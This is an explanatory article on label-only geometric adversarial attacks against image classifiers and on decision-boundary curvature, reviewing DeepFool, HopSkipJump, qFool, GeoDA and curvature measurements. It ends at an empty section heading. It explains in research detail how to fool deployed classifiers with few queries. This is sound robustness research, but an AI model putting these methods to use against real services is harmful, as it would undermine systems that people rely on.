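# Geometric decision-based attacks and the role of boundary curvature in minimal adversarial perturbations

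## Decision boundaries and attacks that see only labels

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Small changes to the image, often too small for a person to notice, can make the classifier return a different label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Geometric decision-based attacks search for the smallest such change when the attacker can see only the labels the classifier returns. They rely on the observation that the surface separating one label from another seems to be nearly flat close to an ordinary photograph, so the attacker can work out roughly which way it faces from a limited number of labels.

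A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, and we can treat it as a single point in d-dimensional space. A neural network computes a score for every class at that point, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Each label therefore fills a region of the space. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes and two classes tie for the top score.

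A perturbation is a list of d numbers added to the image, and its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. If one value rises by 3, another falls by 4 and the rest don't change, the three norms are 7, 5 and 4. The minimal perturbation is the shortest one that changes the label. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define it as the v that minimises ‖v‖₂ subject to x + v having a different label from x. Its length, r, is the distance from the image x to the decision boundary, which they use to measure the classifier's robustness at x.

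### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a score rises fastest. A score-based attacker sees only the score of each class, and can estimate gradients from how the scores change. A decision-based (or hard-label) attacker submits an image and gets back only a label. Each exchange is called a query, and these attackers try to use as few queries as possible.

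Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, named this last category and argued that it fits deployed systems best, since those rarely reveal scores. They also wanted label-only attacks because some defences only hide the gradient. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network so that its output probabilities saturate, had looked strong because it left gradient-based attacks without a usable gradient. Brendel and colleagues' label-only attack still succeeded. On handwritten digits, the perturbations it needed were about as small as on the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, the median squared distance rose from 5.6 to 13 millionths, so the defence helped only a little there.

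In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with full access, and hopes the result also fools the real target. Geometric attacks do not need a substitute. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, separates transfer attacks from decision-based attacks, while *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) counts them as a kind of decision-based attack.

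A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder because the region of the chosen label may be far from the original input, with other regions in between.

### From a crossing to the nearest crossing

Suppose an attacker has the clean image and another image with a different label. For a non-targeted attack, the second image can be the clean image plus enough random noise to change the label. For a targeted attack, it can be any image from the target class. The straight line between the two images must cross the decision boundary, so the attacker queries the midpoint. If its label matches the clean image's, a crossing lies in the half farther from the clean image; otherwise, one lies in the nearer half. Each further query halves the interval again.

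This binary search takes few queries. For ℓ2 attacks, Chen and colleagues stop when the interval has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of its starting length, which takes 26 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image. The search never lands exactly on the boundary, so they keep the misclassified end of the interval, which is itself an adversarial example.

The line from the clean image to a noisy image rarely crosses the boundary near its closest point, because the line's direction does not depend on where that point is. To locate the closest point, imagine a sphere centred on the clean image that grows until it first touches the boundary. It touches at the nearest boundary point, when its radius is r. A smooth boundary cannot cut through the sphere there, because part of the boundary would then lie inside the sphere, closer than the nearest point. The two surfaces therefore share a tangent plane at that point.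 A sphere's radius is perpendicular to its tangent plane, so the line from the image to the nearest boundary point runs along the normal, w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

A flat boundary in two dimensions illustrates this. Suppose the image is at the origin of a plane with coordinates a and b, and the boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10. The normal (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 10/5 = 2 units from the image, and the shortest path follows the normal to the point (1.2, 1.6). An attacker who changes only a needs 3.33 units to reach the boundary, and one who changes only b needs 2.5. Guessing the direction (1, 1), which is about 8 degrees off the normal, gives a distance of 2.02 units, about 1 per cent more than the minimum. The same calculation holds in higher dimensions, where a flat boundary is a hyperplane, so an attacker can compute the minimal perturbation from the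 normal and one point on the boundary.

When the boundary is curved, the shortest perturbation still meets it at a right angle, but longer ones can too. Someone standing off-centre in a round room faces the wall squarely in two directions, towards its nearest point and towards its farthest. There may also be several nearby boundary points that are candidates for the shortest perturbation. When Brendel and colleagues ran their attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar length.

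### Measuring how bent a boundary is

A plane that contains the normal at a point on the decision boundary cuts the boundary along a curve. The circle that best fits this curve at the point has radius R, called the radius of curvature. The curvature is κ = 1/R, so a gentle bend has a large radius and a small curvature. Rotating the plane about the normal gives other curves, which can have different curvatures. The principal curvatures are the values along the surface's main directions of bending, which are perpendicular to one another. A drinking straw of radius R has principal curvatures of zero along its length and 1/R around it, and a sphere of radius R has two equal to 1/R. The boundary of a classifier with d inputs has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point.

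Mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures, so it can be small even when some of them are large. For example, the surface whose height above the (a, b) plane is (a² − b²)/2 is a saddle. At its centre it bends upwards along a with curvature 1 and downwards along b with curvature −1, so its mean curvature is zero, the same as that of a flat sheet. This problem is worse in high dimensions. If ten of a boundary's 150,527 principal curvatures equal 1 and the rest are zero, the mean is about 0.00007, but an attacker whose path runs along one of those ten directions still encounters a curvature of 1.

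Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure curvature without averaging. At each boundary point, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the point while staying inside its region, and they keep the smaller radius. Their κ is the inverse of the smallest such radius over the entire boundary, so one sharp bend anywhere makes it large. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, the best-known geometric attack, motivate their method by the small *mean* curvature of boundaries near data, but their convergence theorem assumes a limit on this ball-based κ. A small mean curvature does not imply a small κ, because at a saddle, sharp bends in opposite directions can cancel in the mean.

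The effect of curvature also depends on how far away the boundary is, so the useful quantity is κr, curvature times minimal distance. To a visitor standing two metres from the wall of a round hall with a radius of 200 metres, the nearby wall looks straight, and κr = 0.01. At the same distance from the wall of a round room with a radius of four metres, κr = 0.5 and the bend is obvious. At the exact centre of either room, κr = 1 and the wall is equally near in every direction. Since κr is a ratio of two lengths, it does not change with scale. It appears in the theorems of Fawzi and colleagues, and Rahmati and colleagues require κr < 1.

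The boundary can curve around the image, or it can bend the other way, with the adversarial region bulging towards the image. A straight search in a slightly wrong direction still reaches a boundary that surrounds the image, but it can miss a bulge altogether. If the boundary curves around the image and its nearest point is at distance r, its curvature there cannot exceed 1/r, because a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer. The curvature of a bulge has no such limit. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the largest ball on one side of the boundary need not be the same size as the largest on the other. Their κ uses only the smaller radius, so it measures how sharply the boundary bends but not in which direction.

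### From DeepFool to HopSkipJump

The idea of replacing a boundary with its tangent plane comes from the white-box setting. DeepFool uses the gap between the current class's score and a rival's. This gap is zero at the boundary, where its gradient points along the normal. At each step the algorithm replaces every gap with its linear approximation, which turns each boundary into a hyperplane, and moves to the nearest hyperplane using the formula from the plane example. One step would be enough if the boundary were flat. Because it is curved, the algorithm repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes, and multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. On GoogLeNet, a network for the large photographic dataset ImageNet, it found perturbations whose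 length averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's, against 4.7 per cent for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the standard form of DeepFool is non-targeted only.

Label-only attacks existed before the Boundary Attack, but for simple models. Brendel and colleagues cite work from 2004 to 2012 on linear classifiers and on classifiers where one class fills a convex region. Their Boundary Attack was the first to work on deep networks and ImageNet photographs. It starts from a badly distorted image that the model misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Each move begins with a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original fixed. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It discards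 any move that restores the correct label.

The attack uses the boundary's flatness only to set its step length. If the boundary is close to flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label, so the attack shortens its steps when far fewer do. Brendel and colleagues remarked in passing that the boundary typically becomes flatter as the walk nears the original image.

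On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the median length of the final perturbations was only about 15 per cent above DeepFool's. But the attack needed 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. A single image would take eleven hours at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service allowed when Chen and colleagues wrote. An attacker who only wants a change that people will not notice can stop much sooner.

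Chen and colleagues pointed out that one way the attack wastes queries is by ignoring the labels of rejected steps, which carry information about where the boundary lies. Two attacks that appeared eight days apart in spring 2019 use this information. In both, the attacker finds a boundary point by binary search, queries many small random displacements around it, and combines the displacements according to their labels to estimate the normal to the boundary.

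qFool and HopSkipJump use the estimated normal differently. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduced qFool on 26 March. In qFool, the attacker goes back to the original image and searches straight along the estimated normal. This makes sense if the boundary is so flat that its normal hardly changes between the sampled point and the point nearest the image, and Liu and colleagues cite Fawzi and colleagues for this flatness. HopSkipJump, from 3 April, makes weaker assumptions about the boundary's geometry. Its attacker steps from the boundary point along the estimated normal, deeper into the misclassified region, then uses binary search to come back towards the image, and repeats the process.

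qFool and HopSkipJump both needed far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. After about 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, qFool's median squared distance was roughly a tenth of the Boundary Attack's. With 1,000 queries on the same architecture, Chen and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance of 9.75 for HopSkipJump and 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. Spread evenly over the image, these distances correspond to about 6 and 24 brightness levels out of 255 per colour value.

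Liu and colleagues also write that the boundary "cannot be treated as flat" over the long distances often involved in targeted attacks, which have to start from a photograph of something else. Their targeted version therefore moves along the boundary in short steps instead of making a single straight search. It re-estimates the normal at each step and stops when the line back to the original image is parallel to the normal.

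*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still divides the field into random walks and attacks that estimate the boundary's normal. It places the Boundary Attack in the first group and HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA in the second, and identifies qFool and GeoDA as the attacks that replace the boundary with a hyperplane. GeoDA appeared in March 2020, and Rahmati and colleagues present qFool as a special case of it.

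## How curved decision boundaries are near images

Rahmati and colleagues designed GeoDA on the assumption that decision boundaries have low mean curvature near data points. Researchers with full access to a network can check this by computing every principal curvature at a boundary point from the derivatives of the network's scores. Others use only the predicted labels to trace the boundary in a two-dimensional slice, then fit a circle to it. The computed curvatures are close to zero in most directions and large in a few. In the slices, the boundary looks fairly straight for non-targeted attacks and strongly curved for targeted ones.

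### A few curved directions among thousands

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of LeNet and NiN (Network in Network), two small networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of 1,000 random validation images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures.

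As in DeepFool, let F be the score of the image's own class minus a rival's, which is zero on the boundary. The curvature at a boundary point z, in a direction v along the surface, is

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The term vᵀHv measures how quickly the slope of F changes along v, and dividing by the length of the gradient turns this into the bend of the surface. A round region of radius R centred on the image gives a quick check. There F(x) = R² − ‖x‖², so vᵀHv = −2‖v‖² in every direction and the gradient at the boundary has length 2R. The formula gives κ = −1/R. The size is right, and the minus sign means that the boundary curves around the image.

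For both networks, the large majority of principal curvatures were approximately zero. The boundary was clearly curved in the few remaining directions, positively in some and negatively in others, with an overall skew toward negative curvature. Fawzi and colleagues show this profile only as a graph averaged over the 1,000 points, so we can't calculate κr from it.

The negative curvatures almost always outweighed the positive ones and so determined the sign of the mean curvature. Near original images, the mean had the same sign at 97 per cent of LeNet's boundary points and 94 per cent of NiN's. Near images that already carried a small adversarial perturbation, it had the opposite sign at 96 and 93 per cent. This is expected because such an image lies just across the boundary, and a surface that curves around a point on one side bulges towards a point on the other. The paper's text calls the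 mean near original images negative, but its table labels it positive, so the interpretation that boundaries tend to curve around images relies on the text and the formula. The researchers used the same asymmetry to detect more than 95 per cent of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, which suggests that it extends to ImageNet networks.

But decision boundaries bulge inwards in some places. If they curved around images everywhere, each region would be convex, and any weighted average of images from one region would stay inside it. On ImageNet networks, weighted averages of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80 per cent of the time, but averages of five or more usually left it. This test does not show whether the inward bulges are close to photographs.

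Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether different images share their curved directions. They collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the ones these images had in common. LeNet's boundary was also highly curved along the leading common directions at 1,000 boundary points near images they had not used. These leading directions look like small, localised stripe patterns.

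Adversarial perturbations overlap with these shared directions far more than chance would predict. The input has 3,072 dimensions, so a random perturbation projected onto the first 200 shared directions keeps √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26 of its length. DeepFool's perturbations kept 0.64 of their length on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, while the difference between two photographs kept only about 0.1.

This matters for the premise because mean curvature describes how the boundary bends in a random direction. Fawzi and colleagues estimate it by averaging the curvature over random directions, which avoids computing thousands of principal curvatures. An attacker moving from a first crossing towards the nearest one does not travel in a random direction. The final perturbation lies partly along the directions in which boundaries bend, so the attacker probably meets more curvature on the way than the mean suggests.

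### What depth alone can do

A deep network's decision boundary need not be flat. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied untrained networks with random weights. They placed a linear classifier on the last layer, where its boundary is a hyperplane, and examined that boundary in input space. They found that its four largest and four smallest principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers.

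The growth occurs when the random weights are large enough to put the network in what Poole and colleagues call the chaotic phase, where each layer pushes nearby inputs further apart. Tracing the boundary back towards the input shows roughly why. Each layer's nonlinearity bends the boundary slightly. If a layer stretches lengths by a factor of 1.5, a bend with radius 3 after the layer has radius 2 before it, so its curvature is 1.5 times as large. Over ten such layers, the curvature grows by a factor of about 58.

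Poole and colleagues offer random networks as a baseline for judging trained ones. They report eight extreme curvatures, and the thousands in between may be close to zero, as they are in LeNet and NiN. But the result shows that depth can produce sharp bends in some directions even without training. The flatness of trained networks therefore has to be measured for each kind of network and each region of the boundary.

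### Flatter between photographs than at the nearest crossing

Recent measurements show that the answer depends on where we look. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed principal curvatures for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used 50 test images, with boundary points in up to ten directions from each. The boundary between two test images had a lower mean curvature than the boundary between a test image and an adversarial one. At every point they found both positive and negative principal curvatures. (The means near adversarial images lean negative for ordinary networks, so "lower" presumably refers to size and ignores the sign.)

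Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary is more curved between an image and its nearest adversarial neighbour than between two photographs. This weakens the premise that boundaries are flat near data. A minimal perturbation ends on the more curved part, so measuring the boundary between two photographs would underestimate its curvature at the point the attacker wants to reach.

However, the short distances to the boundary help the attacker. Paiton and colleagues show their curvature values only in graphs, but they list the network's accuracy at several perturbation lengths. These accuracies imply that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, 46 of their 100 test images had a boundary point within 0.1 and 98 had one within 0.25. At r = 0.1, the curvature would have to be 10 for κr to reach 1.

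Curvature also depends on the choice of directions. Paiton and colleagues restricted the curvature calculation to small sets of directions and found notably larger curvature in sets that led to nearby adversarial images than in random sets. Fawzi and colleagues had already found the same link between curved and adversarial directions in much smaller networks, though they chose the directions differently.

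Their search for adversarial directions gives separate evidence that the boundary is curved. For each of the 100 images, they looked for the nearest crossing, then repeatedly for the nearest crossing in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50. If the boundary were a single hyperplane, the first direction would be its normal and every later direction would run parallel to it, so the search would find only one crossing. A CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, so if all nine boundaries were flat, an exact search that ignored the limits on pixel values would find at most nine crossings.

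The actual search found all 50 crossings for every image, and the tenth was still within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. This does not prove that the boundary is curved, because the search is approximate, and if the first direction slightly misses the true normal, later directions can use the remaining component of that normal. Even so, a single hyperplane poorly describes the whole boundary close to an image, although it may accurately describe the small patch around the nearest crossing.

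Paiton and colleagues agree with the 2017 study that the decision boundaries of ordinary networks tend to have negative curvature, which they define as bowing away from the image. They also write that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance. That limit applies to a boundary that curves around the image, which their definition calls negative. The two studies probably use the same sign convention, but the direction of the bend is less certain than its size.

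#### Formulas and flat pieces

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers used incorrect formulas for curvature. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal 1/R. For a sphere of radius 1, the formula from Poole and colleagues gave an average error of 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten. These errors equal 1/(nR) for n dimensions. We would get the same errors if the formula were correct along the surface but added one false zero for the normal direction, which would make little difference in 3,072 dimensions.

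A related formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli did much worse, with errors in the tens of thousands for large spheres. It omits rescaling the gradient to length one, and Fawzi and colleagues published the same version in 2017. If their code also omitted the rescaling, some of the largest curvatures in their profile could be wrong. The main finding would still hold, because the mistake affects only the normal direction and its links to the other directions, which cannot turn thousands of large curvatures into values near zero.

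A more basic difficulty is that many image classifiers use ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of a huge number of small cells, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, much as a polygon with a thousand straight sides looks like a circle from a distance. The exact curvature is therefore zero at almost every point of the boundary and doesn't measure how the boundary bends over the length of a perturbation.

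One remedy is to estimate curvature by comparing the gradient at two nearby points, as Paiton and colleagues say Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did in later work. The estimate then depends on the distance between the points. Paiton and colleagues instead trained their ResNet-50 with ELU, a smoother activation function, and report that this had little effect on accuracy. Their curvature values therefore describe a network that is similar, but not identical, to those that attackers usually target.

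### Reading curvature from labels

Tracing the boundary with queries avoids second derivatives and measures how much the boundary curves over distances that matter to an attack. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, did this for five images under non-targeted attack and five pairs of images under targeted attack. At the first boundary point of each attack, they used 400 queries to estimate the normal. The estimated normal and the line from the image to the boundary point define a plane. They searched for the boundary in a series of directions within that plane and plotted the result.

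The boundary has low curvature in the non-targeted slices but bends sharply around a narrow adversarial region in the targeted ones. Reza and colleagues don't quantify the curvature, and ten slices are a small sample. The slices also show the boundary at the start of an attack, when the adversarial example is still far from the image. The paper's targeted attacks on ImageNet typically began at an ℓ2 distance of about 85.

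#### Dynamic Curvature Estimation

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimates the curvature of such slices with a method called Dynamic Curvature Estimation. The method runs alongside an attack that moves within a plane from one boundary point to another closer to the image. Many circles pass through both points, some tightly curved and some almost straight. Each circle's closest point to the image lies on a path, and binary search finds where the label changes along that path. The curvature of the circle corresponding to that position is the estimate, κ̂.

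To write this down, let D be the current distance from the image to the first boundary point. Sun divides all lengths by D, which puts the image at (0, 0) and that boundary point at (1, 0). Suppose the direction from the image to the second boundary point makes an angle γ with the direction to the first. Any circle through both points then has its centre (x₀, y₀) on the line

y₀ = (x₀ − ½) tan γ.

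The circle's closest point to the image lies on the straight line towards the centre, at an angle θ with tan θ = y₀/x₀. Once the binary search has found θ, these two equations give the centre, and

κ̂ = 1/√((x₀ − 1)² + y₀²).

The square root is the circle's radius in units of the current distance D, so κ̂ = κD. For example, a boundary with a radius of 20 has κ̂ = 0.5 when the attacker's boundary point is 10 units from the image, and κ̂ = 0.25 when it is 5 units away. This quantity is similar to κr, but it uses D instead of the minimal distance r. Since D is at least as large as r, κ̂ is an upper limit on κr if the curvature is the same at the attacker's point and the closest boundary point.

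The method can fit only circles that bulge towards the image, because it restricts θ to values between 0 and γ, and the image lies outside every circle in that range. When the boundary curves around the image instead, the search ends at the straightest circle in the range and returns a value near zero. Sun's numbers therefore measure how strongly boundaries bulge towards the image, but cannot measure how strongly they curve around it, which Fawzi and colleagues found to be more common.

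Sun reports averages of log κ̂ without giving the base of the logarithm. It cannot be base 10, because Sun discards every estimate above 1,000, which would limit the averages to 3, and some reach 3.44. The natural logarithm is most likely, and the values of κ̂ in brackets below assume it. With base 2, the largest of these values would be about 9 instead of 26.

| Distance D | Targeted: log κ̂ (κ̂) | Non-targeted: log κ̂ (κ̂) |
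|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 to 1 | −1.66 (0.19) | −2.38 (0.09) |
| CIFAR-10, 1 to 2 | −0.63 (0.53) | −1.77 (0.17) |
| CIFAR-10, 2 to 3 | 0.18 (1.2) | −1.19 (0.30) |
| CIFAR-10, 3 to 4 | 1.17 (3.2) | −0.82 (0.44) |
| ImageNet, 0 to 10 | 2.23 (9.3) | −0.67 (0.51) |
| ImageNet, 10 to 20 | 2.43 (11) | 0.12 (1.1) |
| ImageNet, 20 to 30 | 2.93 (19) | −0.37 (0.69) |
| ImageNet, 30 to 40 | 3.24 (26) | −0.89 (0.41) |

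These figures come from 50 pairs of images and two standard networks, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They support the contrast that Reza and colleagues drew between targeted and non-targeted attacks. On ImageNet, the targeted values are at least ten times as large as the non-targeted ones at every distance. But the boundary is hardly flat in the non-targeted case either, since a κ̂ of 0.5 means that its radius of curvature is only twice the attacker's distance from the image.

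Dividing κ̂ by the distance D gives the curvature. If we use the midpoint of each distance range, the targeted ImageNet boundary has a curvature of about 0.75 at 15, 25 and 35 units, so κ̂ falls during the attack only because D does. In the non-targeted case, the curvature rises from about 0.01 at 35 units to about 0.08 at 15. This fits Paiton and colleagues' finding that the CIFAR-10 boundary was more curved close to adversarial images. These estimates also suggest that a flat approximation works best late in an attack mainly because the remaining distance is short.

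#### How far to trust the estimates

The plane is the weakest part of the method because it depends on a poor estimate of the normal. On the CIFAR-10 network, Sun re-estimated the normal using only directions within the plane. The two estimates differed by about 48 degrees when the attack started with 10 queries for the normal, and by 38 degrees when it started with 40.

Slicing a boundary with a tilted plane makes it look more curved than it is. Cutting an orange through its centre gives the largest possible circle, and any cut off to one side gives a smaller, more curved one. A plane tilted by an angle φ from the normal multiplies the apparent curvature by 1/cos φ, which doubles it at 60 degrees. Sun's results are consistent with this, since the average log κ̂ fell from 1.79 to 1.49 as the initial number of queries rose from 10 to 40. Sun instead attributes the drop to a better estimate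 of the normal pointing towards a flatter adversarial region.

Small steps also make the curvature estimate κ̂ more sensitive to errors. The two boundary points are a distance D sin γ apart, and a circle through both must have a radius of at least half that, so κ̂ can be at most 2/sin γ. This limit is 2 for a right angle and grows without bound as γ shrinks. An estimate of 26 is possible only if the attack turned by less than 5 degrees. Large estimates therefore come from small steps, where small errors in locating the boundary matter most.

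The averages of 1.49 to 1.79 also conflict with the main results. They describe the standard CIFAR-10 network at distances between 1 and 2, for which the table above gives −0.63. If the logarithms are natural, the gap is a factor of eight or more, and Sun does not explain it. Comparisons between networks measured in the same way are probably more reliable than any single value of κ̂.

#### Robust models

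The clearest of these comparisons is between standard and robust networks. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a robust model, adds adversarial examples to the training images. For targeted attacks on ImageNet at distances of 30 to 40, Sun found an average log κ̂ of 3.24 for the standard ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 0.80 for three adversarially trained versions. These values correspond to a κ̂ of 26 for the standard network and roughly 1 to 2 for the others. On CIFAR-10, at distances of 1 to 2, log κ̂ was −0.63 for the standard network and ranged from −1.64 to −3.32 for seven robust ones.

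Paiton and colleagues found the same effect by computing second derivatives. Adversarial training flattened their ResNet-50's boundary between test images and near adversarial ones. The difference was larger in directions that led to adversarial images than in random directions. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Sun goes further, writing that curvature tracks the exact degree of robustness, but the figures support this only loosely. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the most robust resisted attack on 83.68 per cent of images and had a log κ̂ of −3.12. The second most robust, at 78.80 per cent, had a flatter boundary, with a log κ̂ of −3.32. Two of the three ImageNet models are also in the wrong order at the shortest distances. Networks trained to withstand common image corruptions, which are not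 designed to fool a classifier, had a log κ̂ between 2.71 and 2.87, so their boundaries were almost as curved as the standard network's.

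## Whether a flatter boundary is easier to cross

A flat boundary is easy to cross only in the sense that an attacker who has found one crossing can easily find the nearest one, which is the property GeoDA relies on. A flat boundary is not necessarily close to the image, and a random change is not necessarily likely to cross it.

Distance and curvature are separate quantities, so a flat boundary can be close to the image or far from it. In trained networks, the flatter boundary is often the more distant one. For example, of the 100 test images that Paiton and colleagues used, 98 had a boundary crossing within a distance of 0.25 on the ordinary ResNet-50, but only 12 did on the adversarially trained one, whose boundary is flatter.

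### Hitting the boundary and finding its nearest point

Suppose an image has d = 150,528 dimensions and the nearest point on a flat boundary is 1 unit away. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the boundary's normal. A random step of length 1 typically moves the image only about 1/√d = 1/388 of a unit along the normal, so the attacker has to travel about 388 units to reach the boundary. Half of all random lines through the image cross the boundary more than 575 units away.

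If the boundary is instead a sphere of radius 10 that encloses the image, the image is 9 units from the centre. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the line from the image to the centre, so by Pythagoras it meets the sphere after about √(10² − 9²) = √19 ≈ 4.4 units. This curved boundary is far easier to hit at random than the flat one.

If the adversarial region is instead a ball of radius 10 centred 11 units from the image, its surface is exactly as curved as the enclosing sphere but bends the other way. A direction hits the ball only if it lies within about 65 degrees of the normal, so its component along the normal must be at least 0.42. That is about 160 times the typical component, so random directions essentially never hit the ball.

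Curvature has a different effect once the attacker has found a crossing and knows the normal there. On a flat boundary, one search from the image along the normal reaches the nearest point. On the enclosing sphere, the normal at the random crossing is 26 degrees off the direction to the nearest point, but a search along it still shortens the perturbation from 4.4 to 1.10, and a second round shortens it to 1.001. For the adversarial ball, given a crossing at the edge of its visible side, one search similarly shortens the perturbation from 4.6 to 1.11.

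| Boundary | Nearest crossing | Typical random crossing | After one search along the exact normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 388 | 1 |
| Sphere of radius 10 around the image | 1 | 4.4 | 1.10 |
| Adversarial ball of radius 10 | 1 | none | 1.11 |

Rahmati and colleagues note that real boundaries bend slightly, so even unlimited queries would leave the estimated direction a little wrong. GeoDA therefore repeats the estimate at each new boundary crossing.

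### The theorem on random noise

Fawzi and colleagues extended the random-direction calculation to curved boundaries. They restrict the perturbation to a random m-dimensional subspace and look for the shortest one that changes the label, with length r_S. This is random noise when m = 1 and the ordinary minimal perturbation when m = d. They call the cases in between semi-random noise.

For a flat boundary, the result follows from how much of the normal the subspace contains. A random m-dimensional subspace keeps about √(m/d) of the normal's length, so the attacker has to go about √(d/m) times as far:

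r_S ≈ √(d/m) · r.

A perturbation confined to a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs to be only ten times the minimum size, which may still be too small to see.

For a curved boundary between two classes, the theorem requires

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d),

where κ is their ball-based curvature, set by the sharpest bend anywhere. Under this condition,

0.875 √ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ r_S/r ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ · √(d/m)

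with probability above 1 − 4δ. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ allow for an unlucky choice of subspace, and depend only on m and δ. At δ = 0.05, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250.

With L classes, the same condition must hold for the boundary with every other class that is not too far away, and the probability drops to 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this is positive only if δ is below about 0.00025.

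The condition tightens quickly as m falls. Putting d = 150,528 and δ = 0.05 into the two-class formula gives these limits:

| Subspace dimension m | √(d/m) | Largest κr allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15,053 (a tenth of d) | 3.2 | 0.019 |
| 1,505 (a hundredth) | 10 | 0.0018 |
| 151 (a thousandth) | 32 | 0.00014 |
| 10 | 123 | 0.0000027 |
| 1 | 388 | 0.0000000012 |

The last limit is so small partly because ζ₂ is about 1,090 when m = 1, but even without that factor, the limit on κr would be about one millionth.

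#### Where curvature enters the proof

Fawzi and colleagues first replace the boundary with balls that touch it at the nearest point. A ball inside the adversarial region gives an upper bound on r_S, since reaching it changes the label, and a ball inside the image's own region gives a lower bound. They then cut each ball with a plane that contains the minimal perturbation and the subspace perturbation, which leaves a circle and its tangent line.

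Curvature makes the distance to a circular boundary differ from the distance to its tangent line. In a direction at an angle θ to the normal, the tangent line is r/cos θ away. The paper's lemma shows that the distance to the circle differs from this by a fraction between −0.625 κr tan²θ and +2.25 κr tan²θ. For a random subspace, tan²θ is about d/m, so the error grows with κr · d/m. A slight bend therefore has little effect in directions close to the normal, but a large effect in directions that go hundreds of units sideways for each unit forward.

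The upper limit also requires tan²θ ≤ 0.2/(κr), because a line at too wide an angle misses the adversarial ball. The exact cut-off is 1/(2κr + (κr)²), so 0.2/(κr) leaves some margin. In the example above, κr = 0.1 and the exact cut-off is 4.8. A random subspace would need about 17 per cent of the full space's dimensions to reach that ball.

#### What the experiments test

Fawzi and colleagues measured r_S/r on four networks, using 1,000 images for each, and divided the average by √(d/m). A flat boundary would give 1. With m = d/100, they found 1.04 for both ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. One version of LeNet gave 1.05 on handwritten digits, and another gave 1.10 on CIFAR-10.

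These results indicate that there is little curvature of the kind in the example. The enclosing sphere of radius 10 would have given 0.36. If curvature caused the whole 4 per cent excess on the ImageNet networks, κr would be only about 0.0008.

Measurements in a random subspace mostly reflect the boundary's mean curvature. A boundary with a few sharply curved directions, like those of LeNet and NiN, could give the same results and still violate the theorem's condition. The agreement is therefore evidence that the mean curvature is low, but it doesn't show that κ is small.

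Because κ is hard to approximate in high dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues drew the boundary in planes containing the minimal perturbation and one random direction instead of estimating κ. The curves bent very little except at junctions, where the boundaries of two rival classes meet. This is why their theorem limits the curvature of each pairwise boundary but not the corners between them.

A further demonstration used perturbations built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. These patterns spanned only 1/228 of the dimensions, for which the formula predicts a perturbation about 15 times as large as the minimum. The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple". The theorem does not strictly cover this case because the subspace was not random, but the result shows that an attacker may need only a small fraction of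 the possible directions.

### Training a network to have low curvature

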